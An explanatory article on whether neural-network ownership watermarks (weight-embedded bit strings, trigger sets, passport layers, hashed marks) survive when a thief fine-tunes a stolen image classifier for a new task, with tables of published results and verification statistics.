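# Do ownership watermarks survive when a stolen model is moved to a new task?

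## What happens to a stolen model and its mark when the task changes?

A neural network watermark is a hidden mark that lets the owner of a trained network recognise a copy of it. Owners want such marks because training is expensive, and a thief who copies the finished file avoids that cost. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the cloud cost of training on the scale of SEER, an image model from Meta, at more than 500,000 dollars. *SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists dishonest cloud providers, colluding administrators and malware as ways the file can leak.

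A thief often wants to use a stolen model for a different task from the one its owner trained it for, so the thief replaces the last layer and retrains. Whether the owner can still find the mark depends on where in the network the mark is, how much of the network the thief retrained, and how much of the retrained model the owner can inspect.

### Encoder and head

Suppose someone steals a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, including automobile, ship and dog. The thief wants to recognise traffic signs instead, using the GTSRB dataset of 51,800 images in 43 classes. Lv and colleagues treat this pair of datasets as the worst case among their image experiments because both the task and the kind of picture change. The classifier's label space, the set of classes it can output, changes from CIFAR-10's ten classes to GTSRB's 43.

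The network has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. The head, usually just the last layer, turns those features into a score for each class. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the simplest case, with a single output, as

f(x) = v · g(x),

where x is the input, g(x) the features that the encoder computes from it, and v the weights of the head. A classifier has one such v for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. In ResNet-18, a common image network, the encoder produces 512 features. A head for ten classes therefore needs 5,120 weights (plus ten constants), and a head for 43 signs needs 22,016. The encoder holds about 11 million. Nearly everything the owner paid for is in the encoder, and that is the part the thief keeps.

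The owner's marked classifier is the base model, and the traffic-sign recogniser that the thief makes from it is the derived model. The thief can do this in two ways. In frozen transfer, which Kumar and colleagues call linear probing, the thief keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only a new head on traffic signs. In full fine-tuning, the thief trains the stolen encoder together with the new head, so every weight in the network can change.

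People call both procedures transfer learning, but the term has another use in the watermarking literature. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a large test of ways to remove marks, uses it for an attack in which the thief never has the victim's weights. The thief instead takes an unrelated pre-trained model and trains it on the victim model's answers, for the same task. Whether a mark can pass to a copy through answers alone is a separate question from whether it survives when a thief reuses stolen weights for a new task.

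### Two families of marks, two ways to check them

One way to mark a model is to train it to give chosen answers to a set of secret inputs, called a trigger set. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract pictures and assigned each a random class, such as "automobile". They then added two of these pictures to every batch of ordinary training images. The marked CIFAR-10 classifier gave the chosen answer for all 100 pictures, while an unmarked one did so for 7, about what guessing among ten classes would produce. The mark did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test images, which was 93.8 percent for the marked model and 93.4 percent for the unmarked one.

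The other family lives in the weights themselves. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in one layer of a network. To read such a weight mark, the owner averages the weights over the layer's filters, which gives a list of numbers w, and combines it with a secret matrix X of random numbers that has one row for each bit:

bit j = 1 if Xⱼ · w ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

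During training, an extra term in the loss pushes each of these products to the correct side of zero. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.97 percent with a 256-bit mark and 8.04 percent without one. Uchida and colleagues put their mark in convolutional layers, which belong to the encoder. They mention in a footnote that people often discard the fully connected layers, which usually form the head, when they fine-tune.

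Which family of marks the owner can use depends on their access to the suspect model. In a white-box check, the owner examines the model's weights or internal features. In a black-box check, the owner can only send inputs and read the outputs. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) points out that a weight mark always needs a white-box check, because nobody can compute Xⱼ · w without w, while a behavioural mark allows a black-box check if it appears in the final output. Some behavioural marks appear only in the activations of inner layers, so they also need a white-box check. Either check yields a score, such as the share of trigger images that get the chosen answer, and the owner declares the mark present if the score passes a decision threshold.

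### Four ways to retrain

Adi and colleagues named four ways of retraining a marked model, and later work has kept the names. The methods differ in whether they keep the old head and which weights they update.

| Variant | Head at the start | Weights that change | Open to a thief who needs 43 classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTLL (fine-tune last layer) | the owner's | head only | no |
| FTAL (fine-tune all layers) | the owner's | all | no |
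| RTLL (re-train last layer) | new, random | head only | yes, as frozen transfer |
| RTAL (re-train all layers) | new, random | all | yes, as full fine-tuning |

A head with ten outputs cannot distinguish 43 signs, so the thief has to discard it. This rules out both variants that begin from the owner's head. Adi and colleagues observe that one can regard RTLL as a switch to a different set of output labels.

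A thief can keep the old head if the old and new tasks have the same number of outputs. *DeepTracer* (2025), which proposes a newer marking method, tests old and new heads, each with the encoder frozen and retrained, for a move from Fashion-MNIST (ten classes of clothing) to MNIST (the ten handwritten digits). The old head has the right number of outputs, but each one must now stand for a digit instead of a garment. Keeping it made almost no difference to accuracy. With the encoder frozen, the derived model reached 69.9 percent with either head. With all layers in training, it reached 86.6 percent with the old head and 86.7 percent with a new one. Retraining the encoder therefore added nearly 17 points. A thief in this position effectively chooses between frozen transfer and full fine-tuning, even though the matching number of classes allows the old head to be kept.

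These abbreviations specify which weights are updated, but not which data is used to update them. Adi and colleagues first ran all four variants on the classifier's original task. They then moved the classifier to another dataset, where it no longer gave the assigned labels to some of the trigger images. A claim that a mark survives RTAL may therefore refer to retraining on the original photographs, which is not evidence that the mark would survive retraining on a new task such as recognizing traffic signs.

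### Why an ordinary thief changes the task

A thief could do everything described so far without having heard of watermarks. *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017), a lesson in the official documentation of the programming library PyTorch, teaches the whole procedure to beginners. It takes a ResNet-18 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and replaces the last layer with a random one that has two outputs. About 120 pictures each of ants and bees are then enough to train it. Training takes less than a minute on a graphics processor, and the best validation accuracy is about 93 percent when all layers are trained and 95 percent when the encoder is frozen. Training a very deep network on ImageNet from scratch took several weeks when Uchida and colleagues wrote. A company with a few hundred labelled pictures and somebody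 else's encoder therefore has good reason to follow the tutorial's procedure.

Whether a thief freezes the stolen encoder or fine-tunes all of it is a commercial choice. Jiang and colleagues took watermarked encoders, trained without labels, and moved them to the task of classifying 43 kinds of traffic sign. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 reached 76.4 percent accuracy when frozen and 78.1 percent after full fine-tuning, a gain too small for some thieves to bother with. A larger encoder trained on ImageNet went from 77.3 to 93.5 percent, and a thief would be very unlikely to sell the weaker version. Full fine-tuning, which puts the mark at most risk, can therefore also be what makes the stolen model saleable.

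Full fine-tuning is not always better, though. Kumar and colleagues compared it with training only a new head on a frozen encoder, using ten datasets. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data (85 percent versus 83), but lower average accuracy on examples of a different kind (59 percent versus 66). Someone who expects the derived model to meet unfamiliar conditions may leave the encoder frozen for that reason alone. Kumar and colleagues also found that training the new head first and then releasing the encoder did better on average than either procedure, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning from a random head. The choice of procedure determines how far the marked weights move, even when the person choosing gives no thought to the mark.

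Li and colleagues separate robustness, a mark's ability to survive ordinary processing, from security, its ability to survive a deliberate attack. By these definitions, a change of task mainly tests robustness. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Jiang and colleagues list full fine-tuning as a removal attack, but in their experiments it also usually improves the thief's accuracy. Retraining the entire encoder from scratch would remove a mark more reliably, but Lv and colleagues assume that thieves won't do this because it would take about as much data, computing power and skill as building a new model.

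### Erased, masked or out of reach

The owner may check a sign recogniser that was derived from the stolen classifier and find no watermark. This can happen in three different ways.

Retraining may erase the mark by changing the weights so much that no check can recover it, whatever access the owner has. Frozen transfer cannot erase a weight mark in the encoder, because it leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. It destroys only what was in the discarded head. Full fine-tuning could in principle erase a mark anywhere in the network, and only experiments can show how often it does.

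The mark may also be masked, which means it is still in the network but no longer shows in the outputs. After frozen transfer, the encoder computes exactly the same features as before for the abstract picture whose chosen answer was "automobile", but the new head can choose only among traffic signs, so its answer might be a speed limit. Lv and colleagues therefore regard trigger checks as infeasible when the new task lacks the chosen label. Adi and colleagues anticipated this problem and saved the original output layer to use in verification.

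Masking can happen even when no particular label is missing. Some encoder marks are designed only so that a picture with a secret pattern on it is classified differently from the same picture without the pattern. Jiang and colleagues object that this check relies on the new classifier being able to handle the owner's test pictures. A sign recogniser is poorly suited to photographs of dogs, so it may assign both versions to the same arbitrary sign. The owner would then see no difference in the answers, even if one persists in the features.

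Finally, the mark may survive but be unreadable to the owner, who lacks the necessary access. The clearest example is the weight mark in a frozen encoder. It is fully intact, but the owner cannot inspect the weights because the thief runs the recogniser on a private server that accepts pictures and returns only the names of signs. Lv and colleagues consider this the typical situation. They also tried SSLGuard, an earlier mark that the owner reads from an encoder's features, and could not verify it on classifiers for CIFAR-10, GTSRB or a third dataset, CINIC-10. Such classifiers use the features internally and never return them.

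What an owner can detect through a black-box check can depend on whether the service returns a confidence score for every class or only the top label. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) tests marks that enter an encoder through altered training data, including how they hold up on new tasks. One of them, SSL-Backdoor, remained visible in the confidence scores after the task changed but was less stable in the top labels. A secret pattern can shift the scores noticeably without changing the top label, so an owner who sees only that label may miss a mark that the scores would have revealed.

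The owner cannot tell from a failed black-box check whether the mark was erased, masked or out of reach. With white-box access, perhaps by court order, the owner could read a weight mark directly or test the encoder separately from the thief's task head. This would recover a mark that was out of reach and often one that was masked, but not one that was erased.

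## Does a mark written into the weights survive a new task?

The owner reads a weight mark by multiplying a list of the network's weights by a secret matrix. This calculation does not depend on labels, so it is the same whether the network's last layer has 10 outputs or 43. Moving the model to a new task can damage the mark only by removing the layer that holds it or by changing that layer's weights enough to alter the result.

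### Writing bits into a layer

Uchida and colleagues hide their mark in one convolutional layer, since people often discard the fully connected ones. A convolutional layer has L filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across its input. Each filter covers S × S positions in each of D input channels, so the layer holds S × S × D × L weights. The order of the filters is arbitrary: anyone can shuffle them, rearrange the next layer to match and get a network that computes the same answers. The owner therefore averages over the filters first,

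w̄ᵢⱼₖ = (1/L) Σₗ Wᵢⱼₖₗ,

and writes the averages as a single list w of M = S × S × D numbers. In the main experiments the layer had 64 filters of 3 × 3 positions and 64 channels, so 36,864 weights shrank to 576 averages.

Each bit is the sign of Xⱼ · w, where Xⱼ is one row of the secret matrix. To fix the bits, the owner adds a term to the training loss:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ E_R(w),

E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], with yⱼ = σ(Xⱼ · w).

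Here E₀ is the ordinary classification loss, bⱼ are the chosen bits, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and λ, set to 0.01, controls the strength of the mark. E_R is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, except that the matrix X stays fixed and training adjusts w. E_R keeps falling as Xⱼ · w moves further from zero on the correct side, so training builds a safety margin beyond getting each sign right, and the mark's survival depends on that margin.

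The choice of key matters too. Uchida and colleagues tried storing each bit in a single number of w, or in the difference between two numbers. Both methods visibly distorted the distribution of the weights and left a much larger embedding loss E_R (0.124 and 0.062) than a random key drawn from a standard normal distribution (0.0005). The random key spreads each bit over all 576 numbers in w. Its main limit is that the mark should have fewer bits than w has numbers.

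Writing the mark into a finished network makes the network less accurate. When Uchida and colleagues changed the trained weights directly until every bit was correct, test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.04 to 10.57 percent. Embedding the mark during training works better because many sets of weights are equally good, and the extra loss term steers training toward one that carries the bits.

### How much drift a mark can take

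Frozen transfer leaves w unchanged, so every product Xⱼ · w and the bit error rate stay the same, however long the thief trains the new head.

In full fine-tuning, w becomes w + δ, where δ is the change that training on the new task causes. Let d be the length of δ, and let m be a bit's margin, the distance of Xⱼ · w from zero. The thief trains without the key, so suppose that δ points in a direction unrelated to it. Because the entries of Xⱼ are independent standard normal numbers, Xⱼ · δ then follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation d. The bit flips if this shift exceeds m in the wrong direction, which has probability

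P(flip) = Φ(−m/d),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an illustrative mark of 256 bits that all have the same margin, the formula gives:

| Margin divided by drift (m/d) | Chance that a bit flips | Expected matching bits out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 256 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 250 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 215 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 177 |
| 0 (no mark left) | 50% | 128 |

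The mark fades slowly. When the drift is as large as the margin, about 215 of the 256 bits still match. An unmarked control would match about 128, with a standard deviation of 8, and its chance of reaching 215 is below one in 10²⁷. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights, does less harm than random drift of the same length, because it reduces all margins in proportion and flips no signs.

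Whether 215 bits are enough depends on the decision threshold. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) requires a forger's chance of a lucky match to be below 1 in 2¹²⁸. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 sets the threshold at 88.29 percent, or 227 of 256 bits. A mark with 215 correct bits would fail, although coincidence could not plausibly explain that many matches. Passing requires a margin of about 1.2 times the drift.

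In their one measurement across tasks, Uchida and colleagues trained a marked network on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 without the extra loss term. The embedding loss rose from 0.00596 to 0.0156, but the bit error rate was zero. A thief would have lost no accuracy by leaving the mark in place, since test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.88 percent, against 7.93 percent for a network that went through both trainings unmarked. When both trainings used CIFAR-10, the embedding loss rose from 0.000476 to 0.000866, again with no bit errors.

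We can roughly estimate from these losses how close the mark came to failing. They must be averages per bit, since an unmarked network with half its bits wrong had a loss of only 1.066. If all bits had the same margin, a loss of 0.00596 would correspond to a margin of about 5.1, and random drift with a length of about 1.4 would explain the whole increase to 0.0156. The ratio m/d would then be about 3.7, and the expected number of flipped bits would be 0.03. Real margins vary from bit to bit, so the weakest bits were more likely to flip than this estimate suggests, but the absence of errors was not luck.

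Later tests on harder transfers found some errors. Yao and colleagues put a mark of the 2017 type into ResNet-18 and into AlexNet, an older image network, gave each a new random head and trained it on another dataset for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They did this in two ways, first retraining every layer and then retraining only the marked layer and the head. The ResNet-18 results were as follows, with accuracy on the new task in brackets:

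| Transfer | Bits correct, all layers retrained | Bits correct, only marked layer and head retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 100% (93.3%) | 85.9% (89.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 97.3% (72.5%) | 70.3% (50.0%) |
| Caltech-256 to Caltech-101 | 100% (78.5%) | 100% (74.0%) |
| Caltech-101 to Caltech-256 | 99.6% (45.7%) | 93.4% (39.0%) |

The number in each dataset's name is roughly its number of classes. Moving to a task with more classes damaged the watermark more than moving to one with fewer, and the 2017 test had moved to one with fewer. The lowest figure when all layers were trained was 92.2 percent, for AlexNet moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, still above the strict threshold.

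Retraining only the marked layer damaged the mark much more, probably because that layer then has to do most of the adapting and its weights change more than they would if the other layers were retrained too. Yao and colleagues count this as a failed attack because accuracy drops so much. That is fair for the move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, since few thieves would accept 50 percent accuracy when they could have 72. In the move to CIFAR-10, however, the thief loses only four points of accuracy and pushes the mark below the threshold. Even the worst result in the table leaves 180 correct bits, which an unmarked network would reach less than once in ten billion attempts, so an owner who fixed the key in advance would still have strong evidence that the match is not a coincidence.

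Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) compared the two kinds of mark in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* and found that trigger sets did far worse. They marked one CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2017-style string of bits and another with a trigger set, then fine-tuned all layers of both for new tasks. The owner could still read every bit after a move to either CIFAR-100 or Caltech-101. The share of trigger images that got the chosen answer fell from 100 percent to 25 percent on CIFAR-100 and to 43.6 percent on Caltech-101. The two classifiers were within a point of each other in accuracy on the new tasks, so the difference does not arise because one learned them less thoroughly.

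### Holding the bits in place

The same experiment showed that a mark can survive transfer and still fail to settle who owns the network. Fan and colleagues froze the marked network and searched for a different key that would produce a different string of bits from the same weights. They found one in about 50 seconds, and this forged mark also survived both transfers at 100 percent.

Their answer was to make the network's accuracy depend on the key. Many networks multiply each channel of a layer by a scale factor γ and add a shift β, and training normally learns both numbers freely. Fan and colleagues calculate them from the layer's filters W and secret inputs that they call passports:

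γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ), β = Avg(W ∗ P_β),

where ∗ denotes convolution and Avg an average over positions. A wrong passport gives wrong scale factors, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to about 10 percent with a random one. A forger who has the original training data can do better, up to 84 percent for AlexNet and 70 percent for ResNet-18, but still falls short of the genuine accuracy of around 90 percent or more.

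The passport layer also holds a readable signature, made up of the signs of the scale factors. Each channel stores one bit, so a layer with 256 channels has room for 32 characters of text. During training, the extra loss

R = Σᵢ max(γ₀ − γᵢbᵢ, 0)

penalises any γᵢ that has the wrong sign or lies closer to zero than γ₀ = 0.1, where bᵢ is +1 or −1. This is again a margin, now enforced directly. Fan and colleagues suggest a further reason why the signs hold. A scale factor near zero almost silences its channel, and the gradient that could carry it across zero fades as well. They had no proof of this, but met no counterexample.

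Fan and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet and ResNet-18 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in both directions, and from each of these to Caltech-101. On average, between 99.91 and 100 percent of the signature's bits survived. Networks of the same two kinds marked with trigger sets still gave between 4.7 and 78.7 percent of the chosen answers, and ResNet-18 never gave more than 14 percent. Fan and colleagues accept a signature only if every bit matches, so the averages just below 100 percent imply that a few checks failed. Those checks would have passed under a threshold that allowed a handful of errors.

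Passports reduce accuracy for anyone who adapts the network to a new task, including paying customers. In one variant, the owner keeps the passport private and users run the network without it. A ResNet-18 marked this way and moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 reached 63.8 percent accuracy, compared with 69.4 percent for a ResNet-18 without passports.

Another way to protect a mark is to reduce the drift instead of enlarging the margin. Averaging over many weights does this because unrelated changes in them partly cancel out. Yao and colleagues propose a mark whose bits are read from averages over groups of weights, and they tested it with and without averaging on a move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.001, the rate in their other fine-tuning tests, every bit survived either way. At 0.01, 96.9 percent of the bits survived with averaging and 81.6 percent without it, but the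 higher rate also lowered the model's accuracy by about two and a half points. Results at a low learning rate, including those in the table of transfers, therefore cover only gentle fine-tuning.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning*, look for a property of the weights that fine-tuning cannot change. Their proof assumes that the input to a convolutional layer is constant across the image within each channel. Every position of a 3 × 3 filter then receives the same value in a given channel, so each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to all nine of that channel's weights and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

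Tang and colleagues express these differences as frequency components. For a filter with K × K weights Wₜₛ in a given channel and a feature map of M × N positions,

F(u, v) = Σₜ Σₛ Wₜₛ · exp(2πi(ut/M + vs/N)).

If u is a positive multiple of M/K below M, the complex factors along t add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all the weights leaves F(u, v) unchanged. The same holds for v and N/K. The owner records these components and compares them with the suspect model's.

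The guarantee is exact only for constant inputs. Tang and colleagues extend it approximately to inputs that contain only the lowest frequencies, meaning features that vary very smoothly across the image. Ordinary transfer does not meet this condition. In a traffic-sign recogniser, for example, a normal convolutional layer receives all the edges, lettering and other fine detail in the features.

Tang and colleagues therefore create the condition artificially. They add a side branch to the network, parallel to the main layers, with a filter at its entrance that passes only the lowest frequencies. The marked weights sit behind this filter. Since the filter works on any input, the argument holds for any new task, as long as the thief keeps the branch. They tested AlexNet and ResNet-18, moving them from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and to Caltech-101. All the recorded components still matched, meaning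 that their cosine similarity was at least 0.995.

The proof covers gradient descent, but a thief who notices an unusual side branch could overwrite or delete it. To discourage tampering, Tang and colleagues train the network to put every image into an extra, meaningless class when someone disturbs the marked weights. Disturbing those weights cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.5 to 41.2 percent. But the extra class belongs to the original head, which a thief discards when moving the model to a new task. The tampering tests used the original tasks, so they do not show whether tampering would still reduce accuracy after the model is given a new head and trained further.

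The owner could also consider the new task when choosing which weights to mark. *Subnetwork-Lossless Robust Watermarking for Hostile Theft Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning Models* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for a small "core subnetwork" that can carry a mark with little effect on the network's ordinary performance. The owner first trains a generator on images from both the old and the new setting, and uses it to make secret inputs that lie just outside both. The owner then adjusts the core subnetwork until the network gives the chosen answers to these inputs. In one network tested, this changed less than 0.05 percent of the weights. The owner also stores correction data in the network, which can restore the original weights exactly if nobody has altered the subnetwork since.

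Jia and colleagues report that marked networks still gave the chosen answer to every secret input after transfer. But their transfers change the kind of picture and keep the same classes. In one, the network learns handwritten digits at some angles and then has to read the same ten digits at others. In another, it learns seven categories, such as dog, guitar and house, from paintings, photographs or cartoons, and then has to recognise them in another style. These transfers don't test a move to different classes, such as from ten kinds of object to 43 traffic signs, where the chosen answers no longer exist. The method also uses data from the new setting at the time of marking. An owner who plans the transfer can supply that data, but an owner seldom knows in advance what a thief will do with a stolen model.

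### When the thief adds a second mark

Fine-tuning for a new task shifts the marked weights only as a side effect. A thief who suspects a mark can shift them much more by writing a second mark into the same layer. In a preliminary test by Uchida and colleagues, a second 256-bit mark flipped 30.9 percent of the first mark's bits in a layer with 576 averaged weights, 8.6 percent in a layer with 1,152 and 0.4 percent in a layer with 2,304. Larger layers have more room for both marks.

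Yao and colleagues combined this attack with a change of task. Their thief knows which layer holds the mark and writes a new one while retraining a ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. When the thief's mark had the same strength λ as the owner's, the owner's 2017-type mark survived intact. When λ was 1,000 times higher, only 53.9 percent of the owner's bits were correct, which is close to chance. Accuracy on the new task fell from 93.3 to 92.9 percent, a much smaller loss than in any of the transfers that damaged the mark by accident.

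Their defence, called NeuralMark, hides which weights within the layer carry the bits. The owner generates a random key matrix K and runs it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string. The resulting 256 bits are both the mark and a filter. The owner repeats the string along the layer's weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. After four rounds of filtering, about one weight in sixteen is left. The owner averages these in groups, multiplies the result by K and trains the model so that the signs of the product match the string, much as in the 2017 method.

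A thief with a different key gets a different string, which selects different weights. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with 16 weights and four-bit strings. If the owner's string is 1010 and the thief's is 0110, each keeps eight weights after one round, four of them in common. After two rounds, each keeps four, with none in common. The hash also makes forgery harder, because nobody can work backwards from a convenient string to a key that produces it.

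All of NeuralMark's bits survived the overwriting test at 1,000 times the owner's strength. Raising the thief's learning rate to 0.01 reduced the surviving bits to 92.2 percent, still above the threshold, and lowered accuracy to 91.6 percent. A rate of 0.1 removed the mark but also lowered accuracy to about 75 percent. All the bits also survived every ordinary transfer that Yao and colleagues tried, including those that retrained only the marked layer and the head.

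### The owner needs the weights

The later designs make a weight mark more durable, but the owner still has to obtain the suspect model's file, or at least the marked layer, in a form the owner can recognise. Uchida and colleagues warn that a thief may be able to rearrange a network's layers without changing the function it computes, and that the owner might then be unable to find the mark. Someone also has to see the key to check the mark, and Yao and colleagues assume a fully trusted third party for this.

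Fan and colleagues tried to reduce the access problem by adding a trigger set to one version of their passport network. The owner would first query the suspect service from outside, and demand the weights only if the trigger images gave the chosen answers. This sequence is sensible for a model still doing its original task. After a change of task, the outside test is less reliable than the signature in the weights. In ResNet-18, between 86 and 95 percent of the trigger images had lost their chosen answers, while the signature was still almost perfectly readable.

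## Can a trigger set be checked once its labels are gone?

A trigger set, unlike a weight mark, depends on labels. The thief's traffic-sign recogniser has no "automobile" class, so its output on the owner's abstract picture neither confirms nor refutes the mark. An owner who obtains the derived model can try to make the test usable again by reattaching the original head to the stolen encoder or by retraining the derived model on its old classes.

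### Putting the old head back

Adi and colleagues save the marked model's output layer so that the trigger set can still be checked. To test a suspect model, the owner replaces the thief's output layer with the saved one and shows the combined network the trigger pictures. The network can then answer with the original labels, such as "automobile".

Whether the network gives that answer depends on how far the thief's training has moved the features. Let g′ be the encoder after the transfer and v_c the head's weights for class c. A trigger picture t with the chosen class c keeps its answer if

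(v_c − v_k) · g′(t) > 0 for every other class k,

leaving out the constants that a head adds to each score. The owner's training made all these differences positive. The thief's training pays no attention to them, because the old head is gone by then, so the answer survives only if the features of t move less than the margin allows.

Adi and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18 classifiers trained from scratch with their 100 abstract pictures. They gave the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers a new random head and retrained all layers for 20 epochs on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training photographs in ten classes. They also moved an ImageNet classifier to CIFAR-10. The last column below gives the probability that uniform random guesses among the original classes would match at least as many of the 100 labels.

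| Transfer | Accuracy on the new task | Triggers with the chosen answer | Same triggers, unmarked model | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 81.9% | 72% | 7% | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| CIFAR-100 to STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% | 1% | 4 × 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 24% | 0% | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

The first transfer, from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, is a mild test of lost labels because nine of STL-10's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, counting "car" as the same class as "automobile". Adi and colleagues also retrained the model gently, at 0.001, the last and smallest learning rate of the original training. In *REFIT*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) started at higher rates, such as 0.05, and brought the trigger accuracy below their decision thresholds.

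If the thief froze the encoder, the features have not changed, so all 100 answers must match. This is why Adi and colleagues call retraining only the last layer "useless" as an attack, and Chen and colleagues write that it fails "by design". An examiner can then conclude from the perfect score only that the encoder is the owner's, which comparing the weights directly would show just as well.

The one practical exception comes from ResNet-18's batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the data that passes through them during training. Unless the thief switches this off, the averages keep changing while the weights are frozen, which shifts the features. The owner may then find fewer than 100 matches even though the encoder's weights are unchanged.

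### What would an unmarked encoder score?

Guessing cannot explain any of these results. Even the weakest-looking one, 24 matches among 1,000 classes, has a probability of

P(X ≥ 24) ≈ C(100, 24) · 0.001²⁴ · 0.999⁷⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵⁰,

where C(100, 24) is the number of ways to choose 24 pictures out of 100. By this measure it is about as strong as the 72 matches among ten classes. Adi and colleagues make the same point informally when they call the ImageNet result significant in view of the number of classes.

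This calculation would be sound if the owner had tested somebody else's complete model. The owner drew the labels at random, so a network that has had no contact with them matches each one with probability 1 in 1,000. Random labels are valuable because this probability holds even though networks don't spread strange pictures evenly over their classes, and one may well classify every abstract picture as a ship.

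Comparing the trigger-set score with uniform guessing is misleading when the owner re-attaches their own head to the suspect encoder, because the owner trained that head on the trigger set. The head could give some of the chosen answers no matter who made the encoder. A court needs to know how many it would give on an innocent company's encoder.

The number is probably small for an encoder trained independently from a random start. Its 512 features mean different things from the owner's and come in a different order, so the saved head would combine them almost arbitrarily. The risk is greater if both parties started from the same public encoder. If the owner fine-tuned it with a trigger set and the other company fine-tuned it for traffic signs, the two encoders may still produce similar features for an abstract picture. The owner's head could then give the chosen answers on the other company's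 encoder too, if the head learned much of the trigger set.

Adi and colleagues ran each unmarked model in the table with its own head on its original task, so those results do not test this. A suitable control would move unmarked encoders to the new task and then attach the owner's saved head. Some of those encoders would descend from the same public model as the owner's.

Chen and colleagues came closer to a calibrated test but did not run this control either. They trained ten unmarked models from different random starts, measured how many trigger images each one matched, and set the decision threshold high enough that none of them passed. For most kinds of trigger set, the threshold was 20 percent on CIFAR-10, 10 percent on CIFAR-100 and 3 percent on a version of ImageNet with small images. They then applied these thresholds to models with a re-attached head, although the ten unmarked models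 had kept their original heads. Even if none of ten models passes, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

One of Chen and colleagues' trigger sets consists of ordinary images, slightly distorted to fool a classifier and labeled with their true class. An unmarked model classifies about half of these images correctly, so they set the threshold for this mark at 58 percent. An owner who assumed that unmarked models score 10 percent would wrongly detect the mark in them.

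### What the formal guarantee covers

All three transfers in the table leave the mark in place by the thresholds of Chen and colleagues, but erase it by the formal definitions that Adi and colleagues give in the same paper as their experiments.

The definitions describe the original task by a function f that gives the right label for every meaningful input. A model is ε-accurate if it gets at most a share ε of these inputs wrong. The mark consists of a set T of trigger images, each with a label that differs from the right one. Before anyone disputes the model, the owner publishes a commitment to each image and each label. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that nobody can read the contents and the owner cannot exchange them later. To verify a claim, a trusted party then takes three steps:

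1. Check that every chosen label is wrong according to f. An abstract picture has no right label, so any label will do.
2. Open the commitments and check that they contain the images and labels the owner now presents.
3. Run the model on the trigger images, and accept the claim if all but a share ε of them get the chosen label.

Step 3 uses the same ε that measures errors on ordinary images, and the proof assumes ε is much smaller than one half. The next table compares the marked models' errors on their original test images with their errors on the trigger set after transfer.

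| Original task | Errors on ordinary test images | Errors on triggers after transfer | Matches needed to rule out guessing | Matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6% | 28% | 65 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26% | 38% | 33 | 62 |
| ImageNet | 33% | 76% | 20 | 24 |

Even if the owner sets ε as high as the marked model's own error rate, every transfer exceeds it, so the ownership claim fails verification in all three cases, including the one with 72 matches.

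An owner can use a different tolerance for each purpose. The fourth column shows how many matches out of 100 would push a guesser's chance below 1 in 2¹²⁸, the standard that Yao and colleagues apply to weight marks. All three results meet it. Instead of guessing, a cheat could commit to ordinary photographs with plausible wrong labels and hope that the model makes those mistakes. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every mistake the model makes helps such a cheat. That would yield about 6 matches in 100 on CIFAR-10, 26 on CIFAR-100 and 33 on ImageNet. A looser threshold can therefore support the ownership claim for the two transfers to STL-10, but not for the ImageNet result, where the owner found 24 matches and a cheat might reach 33.

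A change of task also falls outside what the theorem promises about removal. Adi and colleagues define unremovability through a game. The adversary receives the marked model and wins by producing a model M̃ that fails verification and still does the original task about as well as an unmarked model M:

Pr[M̃(x) = f(x)] ≈ Pr[M(x) = f(x)].

The theorem states that no efficient adversary has more than a negligible chance of winning. A thief who turns the CIFAR-10 classifier into a traffic-sign recogniser does not count as a winner, even if no trace of the mark is left, because the recogniser cannot label a dog or a ship and so fails the accuracy condition. Removing the mark this way would not contradict the theorem, so the theorem does not protect the owner against it.

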